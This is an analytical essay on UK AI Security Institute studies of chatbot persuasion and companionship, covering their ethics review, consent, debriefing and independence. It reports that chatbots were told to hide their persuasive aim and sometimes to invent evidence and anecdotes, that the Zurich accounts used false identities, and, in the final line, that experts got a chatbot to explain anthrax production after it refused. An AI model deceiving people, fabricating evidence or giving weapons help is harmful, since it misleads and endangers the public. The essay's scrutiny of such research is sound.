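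The comparison between chatbot versions is more useful because participants were randomly assigned to them. For every 23 people who talked with a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one additional person fell into this group, or about four in every 100. The difference was larger, one in 11, between people who discussed emotions with a warm chatbot and people who discussed politics with a cold one. That second comparison is closer to real AI companionship, but the group is still defined by a pattern of ratings, not a disorder.

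### Well-being after four weeks

The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being into a score for emotional health and a score for social health. Warm chatbots improved people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable effect on either health score. The 95% interval for emotional health ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. The personal-advice trial had also found no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

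People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one conversation. The emotional group's health was about the same as theirs, and the political group's was 0.09 standard deviations better. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. They may be right, but the single-conversation group was not a randomised control. The published interval for the political group's gain, 0.08 to 0.25, is also far from centred on 0.09, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

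Every group in the trial talked with a chatbot, so the trial can show whether warmth or emotional topics matter, but it gives only weak evidence about whether people would have been better off without one.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

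Neither the type of voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had. This second finding is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation but let participants decide how much to talk. Heavy use might make people lonelier, lonely people might talk with chatbots more, or something else, such as a break-up, might cause both. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use, for example by limiting some to ten minutes a day and allowing others an hour.

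The lack of significant effects is also less informative than in the British trial. With about 327 people per voice type, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.2 standard deviations by the sample-size formula used for the political experiments, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier answers. The British trial could detect a difference of about 0.07 in emotional health. It also compared deliberately warm and cold chatbots, which probably differ more than two friendly voices do.

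Fang and colleagues could observe how much people chose to use a chatbot. The British trial could not, because Kirk and colleagues fixed the schedule and paid people to keep to it, so nobody could show dependence by using the chatbot too much. An AI company can observe voluntary use among millions of its own users, but a government body would need the company to share its data.

### When attachment becomes harmful

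A person can look forward to a daily chatbot conversation and feel sad when it ends without being worse off, much as people do with a television series. Attachment becomes harmful dependence when a person keeps using the chatbot despite clear damage to their health or livelihood, cannot cut down when they want to, or gives up things that matter more to them, such as sleep or friends. To show harmful dependence, researchers would need to measure failed attempts to stop and time lost from other activities, as well as feelings about the chatbot.

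Some studies from 2026 come closer to this, with mixed results. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. This fits the idea that chatbots displace friends, but users chose how much to use the app, so the link may not be causal. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants returned for the second survey, and about a quarter of them (108) had stopped using chatbots.

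*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment in which people sought advice from an AI every other day for three weeks. Its main finding is that contact with other people came to feel harder and less rewarding. This may be an early sign that AI is displacing human contact. Kirk and colleagues found no effect of warm chatbots on social health, although their warm versions were probably more sycophantic too. Both results could be right if people start to enjoy their friends' company less before they see them less often.

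Other evidence suggests that companion chatbots are not especially addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Four weeks is long enough to show that a chatbot's design affects attachment and that its novelty fades, but not what happens after years of use. Participants also spent little time talking to the chatbot. Twenty sessions of five to ten minutes total 1 hour 40 minutes to 3 hours 20 minutes over the month, which a heavy user could exceed in a day.

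Like the personal-advice trial, the month-long trial could have missed serious harm to a few people. If warm chatbots lowered the emotional health of 2% of users by a full standard deviation and did not affect anyone else, the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well within the interval around zero. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerable users may face dangers that a study of the general population cannot detect. They also recruited only adults, although much of the public concern is about teenagers.

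Participants also talked with the chatbot every week about moral dilemmas and about whether to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left the results of these conversations for a separate paper. The results may show whether attachment makes people easier to influence, which is the main security reason for studying companionship.

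## Ethics review, consent and debriefing when a state runs the experiment

In the political experiments, researchers tried to change people's minds about real policies, and they succeeded. The ethics of the experiments therefore depend heavily on what participants agreed to beforehand and what the researchers told them afterwards.

### Who approved the experiments

Three committees approved the 2025 political experiments: a departmental committee at the Oxford Internet Institute, a Research Assurance Board at AISI, and the committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that reviews research on people. Oxford and AISI's board approved the 2026 contest with expert humans, run by Hackenburg and colleagues. Two researchers on the 2025 study, Hause Lin and David Rand, worked at MIT, but nobody from MIT worked on the contest, so the lack of MIT approval is probably not a sign of weaker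 oversight.

According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and data, ethics committees review proposals before the research begins and can reject them unless the researchers make changes. The committees' members generally come from a single academic department or company. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts, who worked on both studies, belong to the department whose committee reviewed the research, which limits how independent the Oxford approval can be.

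The reference numbers suggest that both universities considered the 2025 study low-risk. Oxford uses the code "C1A" for a shorter application form for less risky research, and the "E" in MIT's number appears to mark a study as exempt from full committee review.

An exemption would be consistent with the US Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, which exempts brief, harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree to take part. If researchers deceive participants about the study's purpose, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance that they may be unaware of it or misled about it. The Common Rule covers research that the US government conducts or supports, so it did not apply to a study with British funding, but American universities often apply similar standards to their other research.

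### What is public about AISI's board

The two articles on political persuasion name AISI's board but do not describe it. *RealityTest* (2026), an AISI study of how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI, gives more detail. A committee within AISI's parent department approved that study. The department set up the committee specifically to review research with human participants, and it uses a "Responsible Research Framework". The committee considered ethics and data protection, including whether the study needed a formal assessment of privacy risks. It is probably the same body as the Research Assurance Board, although the study does not use that name.

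There seems to be no public list of the board's members, and no published rules on how the board makes decisions or handles conflicts of interest. This matters because Christopher Summerfield, a senior author of both political studies, is also the research director of the UK AI Security Institute. If board members work for the institute, they may be reviewing the projects of someone with power over their work. He may take no part in the reviews, but outsiders can't check.

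American ethics boards under the Common Rule must have at least five members, including someone who is not a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members may not review their own projects. AISI does not have to follow these rules, but it could show whether it meets the same standard by publishing the names and employers of its ethics reviewers.

The British government's guidance for its own social researchers is less specific about committees and largely leaves departments to organise their own checks. Under the guidance, research should involve informed consent, have a clear public benefit and cause as little harm as possible. *RealityTest* does not explain how the Responsible Research Framework relates to this guidance.

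The complaints procedure in *RealityTest* was not independent either. The consent form told participants to take any concerns to the principal researcher, Sarenne Wallbridge, and promised an acknowledgement within ten working days. Anyone still unhappy who wanted to complain formally had to write to Wallbridge again. Giving participants an address for the committee would fix this with almost no effort.

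The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that governments have a key role in "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI, partly because companies' own safety research follows no common standard. That argument is harder to make for experiments on the public when people can't see who approves them or why.

### What participants knew beforehand

In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants read a consent form saying that they might talk with an AI model. The researchers do not mention any warning about persuasion, and they instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Participants therefore probably did not know that the AI would try to change their minds.

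The researchers had a reason to conceal the chatbot's goal, since a campaign's chatbot probably wouldn't announce its purpose. But telling people might not have changed the results much. Participants in the university election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still succeeded. AISI's returning participants had read an explanation of the research, with no clear sign that this made them harder to persuade. A better test would tell a random half of participants about the chatbot's goal.

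The 2026 contest concealed more, since persuadees did not know whether their partner was human or AI. The researchers never asked them to guess, because most people had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. The secrecy had a good scientific reason, because if persuadees had known, AI's lead over humans could have partly reflected their feelings about machines.

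The same article cites research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. If this is also true of conversations, the researchers could have told persuadees whether their partner was an AI without spoiling the comparison. Some probably guessed anyway, since a person can't write 294 words in under a second.

Concealing the partner's identity is different from lying about it. The main article does not specify how the AI had to answer a persuadee who asked whether it was human. An honest answer would have ended the concealment in that conversation, while a false one would have been a deception to correct afterwards.

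The Common Rule defines minimal risk partly by comparison with the risks of daily life. In a survey for *RealityTest*, 301 of 503 UK adults remembered being unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. A short conversation with an unidentified partner is therefore probably a minimal risk by this standard. But customer service bots are rarely used to change people's political views, so the comparison is more useful for judging the risk of this uncertainty than the risk of persuasion.

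AISI was more open in its trial of personal advice. Luettgau and colleagues clearly told participants that the advice came from a language model, asked them to treat it with caution, and ended each session with information about mental health support. About three-quarters of those who received advice still said they had followed it. Disclosure lets people decide whether to take part, but this result gives little reason to think it protects them from influence.

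### What the debriefing told them

Debriefing means telling participants after a study what it was about and correcting anything misleading they were told. The supplement to the 2025 study has one debriefing text for all three experiments.

The debriefing text clearly and honestly explained that the researchers wanted to measure whether language models could change political views, because they worried that people might soon use such models for political persuasion. It repeated that an AI had written the messages, and it encouraged participants whose views had changed to reflect on how and why. Participants could withdraw their answers by contacting the researcher.

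The debriefing was much less clear about the chatbots' accuracy. Participants read in it that a language model "might not always provide the most accurate or up-to-date information", which is true of every chatbot. It did not mention that the researchers had instructed the model to say false things in some conversations. In the second experiment, 1,840 people who completed the study had talked with a model that was free to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth.

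The storytelling prompt had a similar problem. It told the chatbot to begin with a story about someone it had recently spoken to online. The chatbot had no such acquaintance, so it had to invent one or ignore the instruction. The sample sizes in the supplement add up to about 9,700 conversations with this prompt. Someone who believed that an invented anecdote about a struggling tenant was a real case would have been misled, even if an invented statistic may seem more serious.

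The text also did not mention AISI or the government. Only the researcher's email address hinted at either, because it ended in "dsit.gov.uk", the domain of the institute's parent department. Unless the consent form named the institute, many participants could have finished without realising that a government body had run the experiment. The *RealityTest* consent form was clearer about this, because it named the department as the principal researcher's employer.

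The order of the questions may have made the debriefing less effective. After the conversation, participants saw their old and new scores and had to explain in writing why their view had or had not changed. They then rated the conversation before reading that the AI had been trying to persuade them. Someone who has just written down reasons for a new opinion may be more reluctant to give it up, although seeing the two scores could also help people notice that the chatbot had influenced them.

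The main article on the 2026 contest does not mention a debriefing and leaves the full procedures to a supplement, so it is unclear from the article whether persuadees ever learned which of their partners were AI. By the researchers' reasoning, revealing this between sessions could have affected later conversations, so a full explanation would have had to wait until after each person's last conversation. The researchers could also have told them in the follow-up survey in September 2026.

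### The duty to correct false claims

The fact-checking model rated about 19% of the 466,769 claims in the 2025 study inaccurate. That is roughly 89,000 claims, or an average of about one per persuasive conversation. The actual number could be higher or lower because the model sometimes made mistakes. The inaccurate claims were very unevenly spread, with about seven in each of the most persuasive conversations and none in many others.

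Participants probably couldn't identify the false claims. In the 2026 contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly linked as accurate ones to people's feeling that they had learned a lot. A general warning that AI can be wrong is unlikely to be enough, because people do not know which claims to doubt.

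The 2025 debriefing also did not undo the persuasion. Participants in the first experiment read it at the end of their session, yet 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The debriefing may have reduced the effect, but nobody can tell by how much because every participant was supposed to receive it.

A better debriefing would start with what each person's chatbot had been instructed to do. The survey recorded which prompt each person's chatbot had, so the researchers could have shown an extra sentence to people whose chatbot was allowed to invent evidence. They could also have told everyone that the chatbot had argued for only one side, and briefly summarized the best arguments for the other.

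This would have required 707 summaries. If a language model drafted them and a person spent 15 minutes checking each, the work would take about 177 hours. That is a lot of work for one researcher, but not for a project that paid for tens of thousands of conversations.

Correcting individual claims is harder because the researchers did not check them during the conversations. They checked them between 1 April and 18 May 2025, months after the first experiment, but could still have contacted participants through Prolific, as they did for the one-month follow-up. Paying all 42,357 people £9 an hour to spend two minutes reading corrections would have cost about £13,000, or £17,000 if Prolific charged another third in fees. The total would have been lower because people who had only been in the control group would not have needed a message.

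Automatic corrections could also mislead people. If 10% of the claims rated inaccurate were true, sending out all the corrections would contradict about 8,900 true claims. The researchers could reduce this problem by correcting only claims with very low ratings, linking to the evidence and having a person check the most common claims.

Another option is to stop false claims before participants see them, as the personal-advice trial did with harmful messages. A similar filter for political facts would have to search the web while people waited, so it would probably be slower. It would also have removed part of what the 2025 study measured, since the accuracy of the chatbots' claims was one of its main results. Correcting false claims afterwards therefore seems more suitable for this kind of experiment.

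A debriefing should give people a fair chance to reconsider their new opinion, rather than try to return everyone to their original one. Someone who learned a true and relevant fact about railways has a good reason to keep their new view. Researchers could test debriefings by randomly giving participants the ordinary version, corrections or opposing arguments, and asking for their opinions again a month later. Detecting a one-point difference between two debriefings would take about 3,800 people in each group.

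Some effects of persuasion are harder to undo than a change of opinion. In the political-action study, persuasive conversations led to an estimated 2,400 additional signatures on real petitions. Debriefing should explain how participants can remove their names if they later reconsider, and researchers could ask the organisations involved to leave out signatures that people regret.

### Whether the government had an interest in the outcome

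A government that persuades its own citizens on live political issues might try to win support for its policies. In a democracy, voters are supposed to judge the government, so it seems wrong for the government to pay for chatbots that secretly influence them.

Governments often try to persuade people, for example to stop smoking or get vaccinated, but the public can usually see who is behind a health campaign and what its aim is. The AISI experiments gave participants neither piece of information at the time of the conversation, or at least not clearly. They also dealt with questions on which political parties disagree.

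Some of the ten policies in the first 2025 experiment were closely connected to government decisions. One was that the UK should end the value added tax (VAT) exemption for private schools, which the Labour government did on 1 January 2025, while the experiment was running. About 22,000 persuasive conversations were divided among the ten policies, so roughly 2,200 people talked with a chatbot that argued for the tax change, and nobody talked with one that argued against it.

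But the researchers seem to have picked well-known disputes rather than tried to promote the government's agenda. Another stance was that the UK should lift the limit that restricted some benefits to a family's first two children, which the government was declining to do at the time. Others supported lower immigration and a tax cut for people with high incomes, and four of the ten stances leaned towards the Conservatives.

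The larger set of stances leaned towards Labour. If the computer drew the stances evenly, the AI argued for Labour-leaning positions in about 34,000 of the nearly 70,000 conversations on this set, and for Conservative-leaning ones in about 22,000. There is no evidence that anyone intended this, but a government body should be especially careful to avoid an imbalance in favour of the party in power.

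The effect on national opinion was tiny. If the 2,200 people who discussed private schools were still 3.2 points more supportive after a month, average support among the UK's roughly 55 million adults would rise by 0.0001 points. Even a rise a hundred times larger would be too small to matter. The objection is therefore mainly about principle and what other officials might do with the same methods.

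The government would be harder to accuse of supporting one side if, for each policy, half of the chatbots argued in favour and half against. If both sides were equally persuasive, average opinion would stay about where it was, and the researchers could still compare models and prompts. Participants would still have been persuaded without being told beforehand.

British civil servants normally take extra care before elections to avoid influencing the vote. The third experiment must have run in the weeks around the English local elections of 1 May 2025, because it used a model from 27 March and data collection ended on 12 May. The article does not report whether the researchers paused the experiment, which would be an easy precaution in future.

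### Consent, trust and more persuasive machines

The participants were paid volunteers, and in 2025 they could leave early without losing their fee. But they volunteered with incomplete information. Agreeing to talk with an AI does not amount to consenting to persuasion by a government body, and some people might have refused if they had known about the persuasion and the government's role.

The experiments could also damage trust in official research, or in the government generally, if participants learn that a government chatbot tried to change their politics. None of the political studies measured this. In the first three experiments of the 2026 contest, 2,782 of 4,055 persuadees (69%) answered a survey again five to ten months later, so most were still willing to take part in the research. This is weak evidence about trust because they may not have known who ran the study, and it doesn't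 cover people who only read about it in the news.

Another concern is that the researchers made AI more persuasive in order to study it. In the 2025 study, their reward model increased a small model's persuasive effect by about half. The supplement contains the full wording of the most effective prompt, which a campaign could easily copy. The institute does withhold conversation transcripts, partly because they could help someone train a persuasive model.

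Publishing the prompt probably added little to what a competent campaigner could do. Its instructions to give strong evidence, explain clearly and answer common misconceptions are ordinary advice for persuading people. The reward model is a more serious case because building it required tens of thousands of conversations in which the researchers had measured people's opinions. Publishing the method is less risky than publishing that data or the trained model.

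*RealityTest* is a good example of how researchers can explain such a decision. The researchers acknowledged that their questions could help dishonest companies hide that a chatbot is an AI, and explained why they thought the benefits of better tests outweighed this risk. The ethics statements in the two articles on political persuasion name the committees and mention consent, but don't explain how the committees weighed the danger of making AI more persuasive.

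The main justification for the experiments is that the public needs to know how AI can influence people, and to know it before companies or foreign governments use it. That is a strong reason to run some experiments, but it does not automatically justify 91,000 persuasive conversations. Most of them served to compare methods, which is information that would also be useful to a campaign.

Safer topics would not always have been a good substitute. People have no existing opinion about an invented policy, so a chatbot might change their answers about it much more easily than their answers about immigration. Real issues give more useful results, but they give researchers a greater duty to balance the arguments and correct mistakes.

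### Experiments without consent in Zurich and at Facebook

University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView without asking users for consent. This made the setting more realistic than a paid survey, but users did not know that they were in a study or that they were talking to AI accounts, some of which had invented personal histories.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in advance. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The researchers broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish its results. Review by a university committee therefore doesn't guarantee ethical research, especially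 if researchers can ignore the committee's advice.

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), Kramer, Guillory and Hancock described how Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their news feeds for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer positive posts from their friends, and others saw fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

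The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's general terms as consent. Cornell decided that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had only worked with the results. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about consent, in which it noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule.

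| Experiment | Did people know they were in a study? | What researchers concealed | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI political experiments, 2025 | Yes | That the AI was trying to persuade them | Oxford, MIT and AISI's board |
| AISI contest with expert humans, 2026 | Yes | Whether their partner was human or AI | Oxford and AISI's board |
| Zurich experiment on Reddit, 2025 | No | The study, the AI and the accounts' false identities | University committee, whose advice was not binding |
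| Facebook experiment, published 2014 | No, beyond general terms of use | The study and the changes to people's news feeds | Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review it |

The AISI experiments were clearly more respectful of participants than the Zurich and Facebook experiments, because people chose to take part in a study and could leave. But like the Zurich experiment, they used AI to change people's views without telling them so at the start, and some of the AI systems had instructions to invent things. The size of the effect matters less to this comparison. The Facebook experiment had a tiny effect on each person, and people were angry mainly because nobody had asked for their consent.

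Requiring consent also limits what an experiment can show, because the results come only from people who agreed to take part. A government could get more realistic results by secretly messaging voters, but this would damage trust far more than the University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit did, because people can leave a forum more easily than they can avoid their own government.

### Does government status make approval easier?

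Government involvement seems to have added a reviewer to AISI's joint projects with universities. The Oxford researchers needed their university's approval in any case, and AISI's board reviewed the same experiments. This avoided the gap in the Facebook case, where the organisation running the experiment and the university employing one of the researchers had different responsibilities.

The ethics statement in *RealityTest* names only AISI's internal committee, although the study collected 1,196 voice recordings and its participants lived in 49 countries. A voice recording can identify a person or help someone copy their voice. The researchers took sensible precautions, including limiting access to the recordings and keeping demographic details separate, but no outside committee appears to have checked whether these were enough.

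There is no public evidence that AISI's board approves studies faster or more readily than a university committee would. A government department might be more cautious, because a scandal could embarrass ministers. To compare the board with university committees, outsiders would need to know how many proposals it has received, how often it has required changes or refused approval, and how long its decisions take.

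## Government and university co-authorship, data access and credibility

The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes the 2025 political study as joint work by the Oxford Internet Institute and the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI calls it "AISI's study", carried out with colleagues at universities. It matters who did the work because a ministry, a university and an AI company have different reasons to want a particular result.

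### Who did the work

Hackenburg and colleagues published a statement of each author's tasks in the 2025 study, and there is a similar one for the 2026 contest with expert humans. The table combines the two statements.

| Author | Affiliation | 2025 political study | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobi Hackenburg | AISI and Oxford | Conceived, designed, trained models, analysed, drafted | Conceived, designed, ran, analysed, drafted |
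| Ben Tappin | London School of Economics (LSE) | Conceived, designed, analysed, drafted | Advised on design and statistics |
| Luke Hewitt | Stanford | Designed, trained models, analysed | Advised on design and statistics |
| Christopher Summerfield | AISI and Oxford | Conceived, designed | Advised on design, helped draft, supervised |
| David Rand | MIT and Cornell | Conceived, designed | – |
| Hause Lin | MIT | Hosted models | – |
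| Helen Margetts | Oxford | Edited the article | Edited the article |
| Ed Saunders | AISI | Hosted models | Led the building of the chat platform |
| Sid Black | AISI | Trained models | – |
| Catherine Fist | AISI | Supported the project | – |
| Caroline Wagner | AISI | – | Helped recruit persuaders, run the experiments and draft |
| Hannah Rose Kirk | AISI and Oxford | – | Edited the article |

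In 2025, everyone who designed the experiments, analysed the data or drafted the article had a university post. Two of the three analysts, Tappin and Hewitt, had no AISI affiliation. This is a useful safeguard, because an official who wanted a different result would have needed the cooperation of researchers the government did not employ.

The 2026 contest depended much more on one person. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, Hackenburg designed all four experiments, ran them with Wagner's help and did the statistical analysis. This is not improper, but others are less likely to notice a mistake in the analysis when one person does most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues also named only AISI as a funder, whereas a charity had paid for Tappin's fellowship in 2025.

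### What government and universities gave each other

AISI contributed money and software. Its engineers built the platform that paired thousands of people with a human or AI partner as they arrived, and the personal-advice trial ran on another in-house program, RU Study Apps. A small university group would have to build such tools or pay for them. The universities also did some of the technical work. Lin hosted models and Hewitt trained them.

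In return, AISI got researchers who had studied political persuasion for years, as well as outside ethics review and probably some academic standing. Hackenburg gave readers of both articles his Oxford email address, while participants in the 2025 study were given a government address.

Experienced researchers also come to a study with existing opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a dispute between scholars who think personalised AI persuasion is powerful and others who have found little effect. Five of the study's ten authors had helped write two of the three works cited for the second view. The study then found only a small effect. Its large sample makes this result hard to dismiss, but a replication by researchers from the other side of the dispute would be more convincing than another by the same group.

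### Authors from AI companies

None of the personal-advice trial's ten authors listed a university affiliation. Eight listed only AISI. Max Rollwage worked for Limbic, a London company that makes AI tools for mental health care, and Keno Juechems listed both organisations but did most of his work on the trial while at Limbic.

Both men helped conceive and design the trial, which found that advice from GPT-4o improved well-being no more than a chat about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues note that GPT-4o differs from systems designed specifically for mental health, a distinction that could benefit a company selling such systems. AISI staff did the statistical analysis, which reduces the concern about a potential conflict of interest, but the November 2025 preprint has no competing-interests statement alongside its list of contributions.

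Saffron Huang of Anthropic co-authored the paper on the political-knowledge trials, which tested Anthropic's Claude alongside GPT-4o and Mistral. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that developers' existing safeguards may be enough to stop chatbots from making people less informed on average, a conclusion any AI company would welcome. The results were similar for all three models, so there is no sign that the trials favoured Claude.

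Henry Ogden, another author, worked in the government's AI Policy Directorate, and Summerfield listed a post there as well as at AISI. The study, which was reassuring about AI, therefore had authors from both a company that makes AI and a government office that sets AI policy. Confirmation from people with neither connection would be valuable, although these affiliations do not make the result wrong.

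### Preregistration and peer review

The researchers preregistered all three political experiments from 2025, all four experiments from the 2026 contest, and the tournament that selected its best laypeople. Preregistration prevents them from choosing their main analysis after seeing the results. In 2025, for example, they committed to estimating the effect of model size across all models together. Otherwise, they could have presented the larger effect among open models, or the lack of a clear effect among commercial models, as the main finding.

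The plan for the contest was looser about sample size. The researchers would recruit as many people as Prolific, their schedule and their budget allowed, and aim for about 1,000 conversations with each group of humans. Flexible plans can be a problem because researchers may stop recruiting when the results look good. Checking five times at regular intervals, and stopping at the first significant result, raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%. But each group had 975 to 1,108 conversations, so the researchers seem to have kept close to their target.

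The methods section of the personal-advice trial does not mention preregistration. Its main comparison, between people who got advice and people who discussed hobbies, follows naturally from the design. Its many secondary findings, such as that religious people followed the advice more often, warrant more caution.

*Science* published the 2025 study after peer review, and *PNAS Nexus* published the political-knowledge trials in 2026. Reviewers can spot weak arguments but rarely check the underlying data, and *Science* had to correct the 2025 study's number of participants after publication. Outsiders also know less about the *Science* review than about the review of the university election experiments, because *Nature* published its referees' reports and *Science* normally does not.

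Hackenburg and colleagues posted the 2025 study as a preprint in July, more than four months before it appeared in *Science*. Posting early also makes research done inside a government harder to suppress, because anyone can download the results.

### What outsiders can check without the transcripts

For both political studies, the researchers published their analysis code and the data needed to reproduce the reported results, but not most of the conversations. In 2025, they cited privacy and referred readers to the project's website for news about access. In the 2026 article, Hackenburg and colleagues cite an AISI policy against sharing transcripts with third parties, because transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use them, together with the measured changes in opinion, to train persuasive models. The researchers released 24 examples.

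| Question about the political studies | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| How much did opinions or donations change in each group? | Yes, with the public data and code |
| Did conversations with more factual claims persuade more? | Yes, if they accept the researchers' claim counts |
| Did the fact-checking model count and grade claims correctly? | Only in the 24 examples from 2026 |
| Did the chatbots follow their instructions? | Only in those examples |
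| Would new participants respond in the same way? | Yes, by running the experiment again with the published prompts |

In the 2026 contest, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers put both into one equation. This is evidence that AI did not win simply by writing more. An outsider can rerun the equation, but cannot check whether the fact-checking model missed claims more often in the debaters' short messages than in the AI's long ones. If it did, the result could be misleading, and rerunning the equation would not reveal the problem.

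Both reasons for withholding the transcripts are sensible. People who explain their politics may mention their job, family or health, and removing their names does not always hide who they are. Participants in the personal-advice trial were told before consenting that no chat logs would leave AISI's secure storage, so publishing them would break a promise. The second reason is also strong, because the 2025 reward model needed 56,283 conversations with measured opinions.

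These are good arguments against releasing everything, but releasing a small random sample would carry much less risk. To estimate the share of accurate claims to within 3 percentage points, an outsider would need to check roughly 680 claims if the true share were about 80%. At five claims per conversation, that is about 140 conversations. Claims in the same conversation are often wrong together, so 300 conversations would be safer. That is about half a percent of the number needed for the reward model, and a few people could remove the personal details by hand.

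AISI could also let researchers read transcripts without taking copies. The Office for National Statistics already gives accredited researchers access to sensitive records in this way. AISI has given similarly limited access before, when it coached the debaters with annotated transcripts, although the loss of privacy was smaller because the debaters had taken part in those conversations.

Universities sometimes share more data than AISI does. Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted participants' conversations from their 2024 study of conspiracy beliefs online for the public to browse. Rand was also a senior author of the 2025 AISI study, so the difference probably comes from AISI's rules and the greater danger of releasing data designed to measure persuasion, rather than from the researchers' habits.

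### Replication

A fully independent replication would have a different team and new participants. Some of the existing evidence comes close to this.

In the 2026 contest, AISI gave ordinary Prolific workers the same pay and bonus as in an earlier experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, which also compared AI with people paid to persuade well. AI was more persuasive in both studies. Schoenegger and colleagues had linked AI's advantage partly to "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" that express conviction, but the contest did not support this explanation, because AI used fewer of them than humans did. The two studies were not independent, because Tappin and Hewitt worked on both.

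AISI's own studies differ on how persuasive false claims are. In the third political experiment of 2025, each inaccurate claim was associated with almost no increase in persuasion. In the 2026 contest, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The newer result is more worrying because it suggests that a persuader may lose little by getting facts wrong. Neither study randomly varied the accuracy of individual claims, so it remains unclear whether inaccuracy itself makes a claim less persuasive.

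Outside evidence is mixed too. Chen and colleagues, whose paper has no authors in common with the AISI studies, found that a similar share of the effect remained after about a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations persuade better than written messages, but they acknowledge that this contrasts with smaller recent research, citing Argyle and colleagues.

A university could test the most important finding about prompts for about £4,300 in participant costs, assuming £3 per person including Prolific's fees. If scores varied as much as in the 2025 study, an experiment would need about 720 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the information prompt's advantage over the basic one. Repeating the test of personalisation would take about 41,000 people and cost £123,000 at the same rate. Others are therefore least likely to check the smallest effects, so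 readers have to rely most on AISI for them.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its service for developers in July 2025, the month the preprint appeared, so nobody can exactly repeat the part of the study that used it. Open models such as Llama do not have this problem, because researchers can keep their own copies.

### Studies by companies and by universities alone

AI companies have records of everyday chatbot use that AISI largely lacks. To show that many people ask chatbots for advice, Luettgau and colleagues relied partly on usage analyses that OpenAI and Anthropic had helped produce. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT have studied emotional use of ChatGPT in more than three million conversations, alongside their month-long trial.

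A company earns money when people use its chatbot, and it can decide which questions to study with its data and which results to publish. Outsiders usually cannot get the same records to check those results. University co-authors help with the analysis but still depend on the company for the data. AISI has a clear advantage because it does not sell chatbots and can compare competing products.

Universities working alone have fewer ties to ministers and companies, although some of their researchers take company funding. They have produced much of the evidence that AISI's work lacks, including experiments during real elections and a medical trial with agreed correct answers. They have less money for very large comparisons and often have no engineers of their own.

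### AISI's independence from ministers and companies

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to a ministry that wants Britain to benefit from AI. Ministers might prefer reassuring results, while AISI has an interest in alarming ones, because governments have less reason to fund a security institute if the risks are small. Its published findings do not consistently serve either interest. Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI persuades better than champion debaters, which is awkward for a government that promotes the technology. Luettgau and colleagues reported that chatbots inform people as well as search engines do, which AISI publicised as "contrary to widespread concerns".

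This is encouraging, but it applies only to published results. Public preregistrations can help reveal studies that researchers started but never published. However, the Open Science Framework, where the political experiments are registered, lets researchers keep a registration private for up to four years.

The funding and contribution statements in the two political articles do not mention who, if anyone, can delay or block publication. Journal articles often state that the funder had no role in the research. AISI could not honestly say this, because its staff helped design the experiments. It would instead have to explain who approves an article and whether ministers see it first.

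AISI also depends on AI companies' cooperation to test models before release. Its parent department signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 that included plans to use AI in public services, so the government is a potential customer of companies whose models it tests. Staff ties may also influence the institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes it as staffed by alumni of OpenAI and Google, who may sympathise with former colleagues but also know where to look for faults. The same article describes four experts in London getting a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax after it had refused.

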